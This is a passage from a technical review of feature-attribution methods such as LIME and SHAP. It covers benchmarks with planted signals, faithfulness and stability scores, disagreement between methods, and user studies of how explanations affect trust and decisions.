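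LIME often produced no sensible map. It did better on a version of the benchmark with 8 × 8 images, which suggests that the number of features was the problem. With default settings, LIME probably had to estimate a coefficient for each of 4,096 pixels instead of a few dozen superpixels. The result is therefore a reason for caution about running LIME on single pixels, but it is only weak evidence about how well LIME works in its usual form, with superpixels.

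The edge detector also had an advantage, because smoothing the background leaves the shapes with the only sharp edges in the image. Since an edge detector doesn't explain the network, its success shows that a map can score well on this test by finding the conspicuous object, whatever the network does.

*Feature salience* (2026) tests attribution methods with translucent watermarks that were absent, tied to one class or scattered at random. Across the methods, the importance assigned to a watermark depended more on how conspicuous it was than on whether the network had learned to associate it with a class. Reversing the coding, so that bright pixels had small values, substantially reduced the watermarks' attributions. A baseline of zero would produce such an effect, because pixels with values close to the baseline tend to receive little attribution.

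### Correct about the data or about the network?

Clark and colleagues count any attribution outside the shapes as an error, even when the network uses those pixels. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus the background brightness, a = s + n, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the background, b = n. A network can recover the signal by computing a − b. The second pixel, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, is unrelated to the class, but the network needs it to cancel the background. If s = 1 and n = 2, and both pixels average zero, the marginal SHAP values are 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second.

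The −2 is a false positive in the benchmark, but it describes the network correctly, because setting the second pixel to zero would change the output from 1 to 3. Clark and colleagues reply that users often expect an explanation to point out features that are really related to the class. The right standard depends on the purpose of the explanation, as does the choice between marginal and conditional values. Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on unsmoothed noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, which creates many suppressors, so part of the drop may be due to explanations that describe the network correctly.

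The same difficulty could affect Zhou and colleagues' results. A network might compare the centre of a photograph with its surroundings to tell whether the centre has been darkened, in which case some attribution outside the centre would be right.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests LIME and SHAP on a network trained on synthetic tables with 20 columns and three classes. Both methods agreed better with the intended answer on a linear table than on two others. For those two, the benchmark defines the right answer as each value multiplied by the gradient of the true score. For f = x₁² + x₂ at the point (1, 1), this gives 2 and 1, while the exact Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 1 and 1. An exact SHAP calculation would therefore lose points. The paper's proposed method is also based on gradients.

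Even when the definition of the right answer is undisputed, a trained network may solve the task in a way the designers didn't intend. Many models can fit the same data equally well, so *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known data must be paired with a hand-built model. *VARSHAP* (2025) runs SHAP and LIME on simulated patients, once with the function that generated the data and once with a network trained on them. If an explanation is right for the function but wrong for the network, the network may have learned a different function.

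### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In all these tests, the researchers knew where to look. A developer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag on X-rays also knows where to look, and can test this directly by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and counting how often the prediction changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this count to establish the right answer in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They treated a network as relying on the tag if adding it switched more than 85% of predictions to the tag's class, and as ignoring the tag if it switched fewer than 10%.

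They tested integrated gradients, which GradientSHAP extends to many baselines. They did not test SHAP or LIME. The table shows how similar the maps for tagged images were to a map of the tag alone. A score of 1 means identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
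| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

In the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag almost equally whether or not the network used it. A developer who took the highlighting as proof that the network used the tag would have wrongly rejected a network that ignored it. The black baseline may be partly responsible, since bright letters differ from black more than most of the image does.

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag also has to come across it. On images without the tag, the two networks' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb. So the maps differed, but they couldn't highlight an absent tag, and a developer normally has no clean network for comparison. If a tag appears in 20% of the images, ten randomly chosen explanations include at least one tagged image with 89% probability. If it appears in 1%, the probability is about 10%.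 Selecting varied explanations, as SP-LIME does, should improve these odds for text and tables.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classifiers that includes LIME, describes a further difficulty with automatic detection. A detector can rank nearly all shortcuts above harmless words and still fail in practice if the gap between the two groups is small, because its accuracy then depends on choosing exactly the right threshold.

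### How realistic planted signals are

Some shortcuts that classifiers learn unprompted look much like planted ones, such as watermarks. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, a support vector machine rather than a deep network, reached 94% accuracy partly by using the word "Posting". The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on it.

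Planted signals are usually stronger than ordinary shortcuts, which compete with real evidence. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, only the planted signal predicted the label. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varied the share of watermarked images used to train networks to distinguish horses from zebras. At a share of 25%, accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between watermarked and clean test images. At the highest share, the difference was 50 points, because the network had learned only the watermark. A well-known accidental watermark in the Pascal VOC photo collection appears in about 20% of images. A test with a perfect shortcut is therefore easier than the problem a developer would face with that collection.

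Many learned shortcuts also have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image. When they planted a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag, none of the attribution methods they tested reliably revealed it, even though they knew it was there. Realistic backgrounds matter less. When Hesse and colleagues placed their birds against real photographs, the scores hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the backgrounds.

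Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train a network that is certain to use a known signal and check that the chosen explanation method finds it. This test is most useful if the planted signal is about as faint, rare and spread out as the faults the developers fear. For a scanner effect, that would mean changing the contrast of whole images from one hospital rather than stamping a tag in the corner.

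## Faithfulness scores, stability and disagreement between methods

Without known answers to compare with, researchers often remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes a lot.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee ran such a test on a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST. They used each method's attributions to choose the 20% of pixels whose removal should do most to turn an 8 into a 3, masked those pixels, and measured the change in the log odds of the two classes. Over 20 images, methods that came closer to exact SHAP values produced larger changes. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, and Lundberg and Lee applied LIME to single pixels instead of superpixels to improve its results.

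Results from twenty images and one network are weak evidence. The pair of digits is also convenient for a masking test, because erasing the left side of an 8 leaves a 3, but masking strokes could not turn a 3 into an 8.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The choice of 20% is arbitrary, so many researchers plot the score as they remove features one at a time from the full input (deletion) or add them back to an empty one (insertion), starting with the highest attribution. As in the earlier image tests, a low average score is better for deletion and a high one is better for insertion.

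In the review "not bad film", LIME ranks "not" first, "bad" second and "film" last. The table compares this order with one that ranks the irrelevant word "film" above "bad".

| Order | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.625 |
| not, film, bad | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.525 |

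The deletion score is better for the order that ranks "film" above "bad", because once "not" is gone, "bad" keeps the classifier's score low until it is removed too. The insertion score is better for LIME's order, because adding "bad" raises the classifier's score once "not" is present. SHAP gives both "bad" and "film" zero, so its deletion and insertion scores depend on how the software breaks the tie.

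Two related scores apply to a set R of selected features, such as the two words with the largest attributions:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on the selected features, and low sufficiency means that these features alone are enough to reproduce it. For "not" and "bad", comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. For "not" and "film", comprehensiveness is 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.4. The pair with the irrelevant word "film" therefore scores better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

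Comprehensiveness and deletion curves can also undervalue duplicate evidence, as in the "1 OR 1" example. If either "superb" or "excellent" is enough for a positive rating, an explanation that highlights only "superb" gets a comprehensiveness of zero.

Sufficiency and insertion curves depend on how the network treats nearly empty inputs, which rarely resemble its training data. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured sufficiency for LegalBERT, a language network they trained to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They kept the tokens (words or word pieces) with the largest attributions and replaced all others with a placeholder. The predicted probability changed by 0.129 on average when they kept 1% of the tokens and by 0.128 when they kept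 10%. With integrated gradients, the changes were 0.128 and 0.124.

If keeping ten times as many tokens makes no difference, the score probably depends more on the placeholders than on the explanation. The SHAP attributions may also have been poor, because KernelSHAP used only 128 masks for inputs of up to 512 tokens. A regression with fewer masks than tokens cannot determine a separate attribution for each token. Testing randomly chosen tokens in the same way would show whether either ranking contains useful information.

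To reduce stereotypes, El Kacemi and colleagues also retrained the network with a penalty that pushed apart its internal representations of words with opposite meanings. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, but SHAP's sufficiency at 1% worsened from 0.129 to 0.160. Pairing the words at random had a similar effect. Comprehensiveness stayed about the same. The researchers leave open whether the network's reasoning changed or only how the attributions were spread over the tokens. A third possibility is that the retrained network responds differently to placeholders.

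### Retraining after removal

Some researchers use Remove and Retrain (ROAR) to avoid unfamiliar inputs. They remove the highest-ranked features from the whole training set and train a new model. If accuracy falls sharply, they conclude that the explanation found important features.

ROAR can fail when features overlap. In the earlier example, the model uses only x₁, although x₂ always equals it. If either feature reveals the class perfectly, a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ and still reach 100% accuracy, so an explanation that gives x₁ all the credit appears worthless. Removing both features lowers accuracy to 50% if the classes are equally common. ROAR therefore favors conditional SHAP values, which credit both features.

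The position of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. If an explanation method marks the top of every cat photograph and the bottom of every dog photograph, the new network can tell cats from dogs by where the grey area is. Accuracy then stays high even if the removed pixels were important.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, because every explanation method and every share of removed features needs its own model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who use explanations often have no access to the underlying model.

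### Two audits with opposite results

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues tested explanations of classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (November 2026). They replaced each of the highest-ranked features with its average value and recorded how far the correct class's score fell. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these drops and the sizes of the attributions. For a fully connected deep network, it averaged 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME across four datasets. SHAP also scored higher than LIME on random forests (0.79 against 0.38) and boosted trees (0.58 against 0.23).

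One study measured repeatability by explaining the same input several times and comparing the sets of top features. A score of 1 means the sets were identical. For the deep network, SHAP scored 1.00 and LIME scored 0.63. SHAP's perfect score shows only that this version made no random choices once its settings were fixed.

LIME's 0.63 is an average of very different results. The table gives LIME's scores for the deep network with ordinary samples and with samples that obey the rules of network traffic, such as the rule that the average packet length cannot exceed the maximum.

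| Dataset | Faithfulness, ordinary samples | Faithfulness, rule-abiding samples | Repeatability, ordinary samples | Repeatability, rule-abiding samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| **Average** | **0.28** | **−0.07** | **0.63** | **0.46** |

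On two datasets, LIME's top features were the same in every run when it drew ordinary samples, but varied considerably when it drew rule-abiding ones. The paper does not report how many runs or top features the researchers compared, so its repeatability scores are hard to judge against those of other studies.

The sign of LIME's faithfulness score changed on all four datasets when the samples followed the rules. The explanations did not necessarily get worse, because the faithfulness test still replaced features with averages, which can break the same rules. The score therefore depended partly on how the network behaved on inputs that the new samples were designed to exclude.

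An August 2026 audit by Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, seems to contradict the ranking of SHAP above LIME. For each model, they audited explanations of 30 predictions of malnutrition levels in Madagascar, using a dataset with 253 records and 83 features. For a neural network with three hidden layers, LIME had a fidelity of 0.984 and SHAP had 0.839 when they replaced each method's top three features with averages.

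They describe a fidelity near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. But their formula is

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is close to 1 when the prediction hardly changes. LIME's 0.984 therefore means that replacing its top three features changed the prediction by only 1.6% on average, compared with 16.1% for SHAP.

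| Features replaced | Fidelity, SHAP | Fidelity, LIME | Change in prediction, SHAP | Change in prediction, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.984 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.976 | 19% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.734 | 0.957 | 27% | 4% |
| 41 | 0.703 | 0.773 | 30% | 23% |
| 82 | 0.735 | 0.734 | 27% | 27% |

On this reading, SHAP was better than LIME in both audits at identifying features whose replacement changes a neural network's output. The last row is a check, since replacing 82 of 83 features should have nearly the same effect whichever method ranked them.

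The misreading also affects Ralinirina and colleagues' "Trust Score", the average of fidelity and stability. For the neural network, this score is 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. Replacing fidelity with the change in the prediction gives about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. The evidence favouring SHAP is limited because it comes from one small dataset. With a more strongly regularised network, the changes for the top three features were only 2% for LIME and 5% for SHAP.

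The two audits define stability differently. Ralinirina and colleagues added random noise to the input and compared the explanations before and after. For the neural network, SHAP scored 0.69 and LIME 0.74, where 1 means no change. The score reflects both the explainer's sampling noise and real differences in how the network treats the altered input, which a faithful explanation should show.

Both audits also replaced features with their averages. This suits marginal SHAP values better than LIME, because in linear models marginal SHAP values exactly match the effect of that replacement, whereas LIME compares quartiles.

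### Models that are about equally accurate

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb trained 85 models on each of two datasets, house prices and wine ratings. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. Then, instead of using averages, they shifted single features by a fixed amount and checked whether shifting features with larger attributions changed the prediction more.

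| Measure | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked feature has at least as much effect as the highest-ranked | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between attribution and effect | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |

LIME did slightly better here, probably because its coefficients are closer to local effects. On the wine data, where the features are correlated, both methods often ranked them wrongly by this standard. Random attributions would have a rank correlation of about zero.

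The test also helps interpret differences between explanations of similar models. If SHAP ranks different features first for two models, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This failed for 76% of such pairs on the house data and 66% on the wine data, about what random attributions would give. Different SHAP explanations for two equally accurate models therefore don't show that the models use different strategies. LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for both models, but Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether that feature really dominated or LIME missed differences between the models.

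The results are only indirect evidence about deep classifiers, because both tasks required predicting a number rather than a class, and no neural network was accurate enough to be included in the comparison.

### Reducing LIME's variation between runs

LIME's coefficients vary between runs because each run uses different random masks. Suppose LIME uses 1,000 equally weighted masks and keeps each superpixel half the time. Suppose also that the classifier's scores deviate from the surrogate's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each coefficient then has a standard error of 2 × 0.2/√1000 ≈ 0.013, and two superpixels with true coefficients of 0.03 and 0.02 would appear in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. With 4,000 masks, this falls to about 13%.

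Fixing the random seed makes all runs identical but doesn't make the coefficients more accurate. Several variants of LIME try to reduce the variation between seeds.

S-LIME increases the number of masks until a statistical test indicates that another run would probably select the same features. In the example, it would keep sampling until the gap between 0.03 and 0.02 was clear. This can take many network evaluations when two features are almost equally important.

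BayLIME combines the sampled scores with prior knowledge, such as attributions from another method or an expert's expectations. A simplified version of its formula is

coefficient = w · prior value + (1 − w) · estimate from the masks.

With a weight of w = 0.5 on the prior, the variation between runs is half as large. This weight shrinks as LIME draws more masks. However, a stable result can reflect a strong prior more than the classifier. With w = 1, every run would give the same coefficients, and the classifier would have no influence on them.

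GLIME, from Tan and colleagues, samples inputs near the original more often instead of giving distant samples little weight. All samples can then be weighted equally, and the coefficients converge sooner. An analyst can also choose a different sampling distribution, but this changes the values the coefficients converge to.

None of these variants lets a linear surrogate represent "not bad", and S-LIME can only make LIME's usual answer more precise. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) call the number of variants overwhelming, and they maintain a website to help users choose.

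### The disagreement problem

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction, even when each gives stable results. Krishna and colleagues call this the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

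The data scientists cared less about the numbers than about what they would conclude from them. All but one thought values from different methods were not directly comparable. Twenty-one considered explanations to disagree if their top features differed, 19 mentioned opposite signs, and 18 mentioned a different order. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

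Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

For "not bad film" and k = 2, LIME's top two features are "not" and "bad". SHAP's are "not" and either "bad" or "film", which are tied, so the agreement is 1 or 1/2, depending on how the tie is broken. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

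They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement for all types of model, including deep networks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in this study was below 0.5. The November 2026 audit of intrusion detection found even less agreement in one case, with a rank correlation of −0.14 between LIME and SHAP for the same deep network on the NSL-KDD data. Features that ranked high with one method therefore tended slightly to rank low with the other.

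In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Krishna and colleagues warn that people may therefore base important decisions on misleading explanations. A model's builder can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

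Some disagreements between methods, such as the one over "bad", do not involve an error. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, since each method's answer depends on assumptions about baselines, samples and removed features. Their view is useful when an analyst can say which assumptions fit the task, but sampling errors and poorly fitting surrogates are still errors.

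*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. Developers can then choose how much disagreement to accept. This could help if training makes the network simpler near its inputs, because methods that treat interactions differently would then give more similar explanations. But agreement alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can use the same unsuitable baseline.

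### When faithfulness scores conflict

Faithfulness scores cannot always settle such disagreements, because the scores can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) demonstrates this with a four-feature model that gives the input a score of 20. The paper compares three explanations using sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. In this example, infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in the model's score when that feature alone is removed. These drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1.

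| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different set of attributions scores best on each measure. The attributions in the first row match the single-feature drops perfectly, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so the sufficiency of these attributions is 20 − 1 = 19. The model is not especially erratic, since restoring a feature never lowers its score.

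Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean, which changed inputs are relevant, and how to combine the results. They want evaluators to justify these decisions by the explanation's purpose instead of seeking a single best score.

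American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. To find these reasons, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors. It then uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among these factors. The notice to the applicant names the factors with the largest contributions.

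The notice is meant to tell applicants where they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The official guidance on the rules gives a similar example, in which the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger one.

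Interactions are harder to resolve. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice that gives two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

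Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose the model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so both factors would score zero, and the notice could leave out the actual reason for the refusal.

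## Experiments with people

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. Researchers who test SHAP and LIME with people measure trust (whether people are willing to rely on the model), understanding (for example, whether they can predict its output) and the accuracy of the decisions people make with the model's help. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

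To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the prediction without the explanation. If the comparison group sees neither, the prediction alone may account for any difference between the groups.

### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people for the paper that introduced LIME. Two used the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, in which irrelevant header words such as "Posting" predict the label. The researchers trained one support vector machine on the original messages and another on messages with many of these words removed, then tested both on 819 web pages about each subject.

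| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Of the two classifiers in the experiment, the one with higher accuracy on newsgroup messages was the worse one. Workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, who were not experts in machine learning, saw six messages each, with up to six important words for each classifier side by side. They then picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Workers chose correctly more often with LIME than with greedy removal, and more often when SP-LIME's method selected the messages than when they were drawn at random. Each of the four combinations of explanation and selection method had 100 participants. No group judged the classifiers without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much any of the explanation methods helps.

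In the second experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier for each worker. They then showed each new version to five more workers, retrained it for each of them, and repeated this step once to get 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the messages.

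Because the web pages came from a different source, the higher accuracy is good evidence that the repairs worked. However, the task was easy for this approach. Most people can tell that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion, and a classifier whose only input is which words occur can't use a word that the researchers have deleted. A shortcut such as a scanner effect would be harder to remove because it doesn't correspond to a single feature.

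### Recognising a bad image classifier

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. It was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. As a result, it mainly detected snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

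| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

After seeing the explanations, the students trusted the classifier less and understood it better, which is the right outcome for a bad classifier. But no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the classifier worked. A second look seems unlikely to explain the whole change, but how much it explains is unknown. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME helps people distinguish bad classifiers from good ones.

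### Dividing credit in simple stories

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP values match people's intuitions. In one story, a patient's sickness score is 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns $1 for each correct answer by its top scorer. Fifty-two people divided the $5 among the three men.

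In the first story, SHAP gives each of the two symptoms 1 point. In the second, it gives the three men $3, $2 and $0. Either of two men could have earned the first $4, so they share it equally, and the better of the two also gets the last dollar. Participants' most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or the original DeepLIFT. The second story is more informative, because any method that treats the symptoms alike and distributes the whole score gives each symptom 1 point in the first.

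The participants knew the complete rule in each story, but people usually want an explanation because they don't know how the model works. The experiment therefore tests whether SHAP divides credit as people would, not whether its numbers are useful to them. An intuitive answer can still mislead. In the sickness story, the cough gets +1, but without it the patient's score would rise from 2 to 5. A reader who saw only the attributions would probably expect the score to fall.

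### Predicting what a network will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from a table whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

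In one test, students studied 16 inputs with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the other test, they saw an input with the network's prediction and predicted the network's output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Half of the network's predictions were wrong, so students could not succeed by giving the true label.

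Across the two tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, from an average of about 63% (95% confidence interval about −9 to 11 points). The experiment found no evidence that LIME helps with text, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm.

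Students had more practice by the second round, which could have raised their accuracy. But with the same practice, accuracy on the income data rose by only 0.3 to 5.3 points for the other four explanation methods. Chance is harder to rule out, because the researchers tested five methods on two datasets. If none of the methods had any effect, at least one result as strong as LIME's (p = 0.014) would still occur about 13% of the time.

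One film review shows why LIME may help less with text. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated a version with three words replaced, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME's explanation of the original had a constant of 0.91 and five words with weights below 0.04, so it did not indicate that changing a few words would reverse the rating. Since LIME only removes words, its explanation of the original cannot cover a new word such as "devoid".

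The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating in both domains, with 5.4 out of 7 for the income data and 4.8 for the reviews. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students did better with explanations they rated highly. Users' ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what users can do with an explanation.

Understanding a model can also mean knowing how to change its predictions. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which participants edited hotel reviews to make BERT less confident in its classification. Explanations from LIME and integrated gradients did not help them, but the coefficients of a linear model trained to imitate BERT across many reviews did. These coefficients may have been more useful for finding replacement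 words because they also cover words that are not in the review.

Technical training doesn't prevent misreadings. Galinkin also cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misused explanations from tools such as SHAP and relied on them too much.

### Accepting a network's advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured whether explanations improve decisions. Crowd workers judged 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, with advice from RoBERTa, a language network related to BERT. Each condition had about 100 participants. The researchers chose reviews on which the network was right 84% of the time, about as often as people were. They paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which participants could not reach by copying the network. The table gives the results for beer reviews.

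| Who decided, and with what help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 84% |
| People alone | 82% |
| People with the network's advice and confidence | 89% |
| People with advice, confidence and words highlighted by LIME | 88% |

The advice helped, but the highlighted words added no clear benefit. The one-point difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, and the researchers found no significant difference for book reviews either.

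The average combines opposite effects. For beer reviews, highlighting made participants more willing to accept the network's advice whether or not it was good, so they were more accurate when the network was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, highlighting raised accuracy by 5% when the network was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the network's mistakes on books, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

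More convincing explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers selected a persuasive phrase for each class by hand. For beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's equivalent explanations, but accuracy did not differ significantly. A persuasive phrase in favour of wrong advice can make the mistake harder to notice.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both classes whenever the network was unsure. Participants then agreed with uncertain advice less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they could still miss mistakes that the network made with high confidence.

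Explanations may have had little to add in this task, since people could read a whole review and judge it in about 17 seconds. About 30% of the participants who mentioned using the highlighted words said the words helped them read faster. The researchers did not examine speed, so they may have missed this benefit.

### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Two studies tested explanations with experts doing their usual work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional analysts to approve or reject payments that a retailer's fraud model had found hard to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation that listed six features. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues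 (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using transactions that were new to them. Both studies used a random forest, not a deep network.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Sure of the decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% | 12% |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% | 24% |
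| Transaction, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 67 s | 9.7% | 27% |
| Transaction, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 58 s | 11.6% | 36% |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Half of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the analysts' daily work, so analysts who expected mostly genuine payments may have approved too many.

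The 2022 study used the actual fraud rate and 500 transactions for each condition. Analysts could also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, which added ten minutes to the decision time. To estimate lost revenue, the researchers counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times the payment and a rejected genuine purchase as 0.8 times the payment. Accuracy alone would be misleading because approving every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

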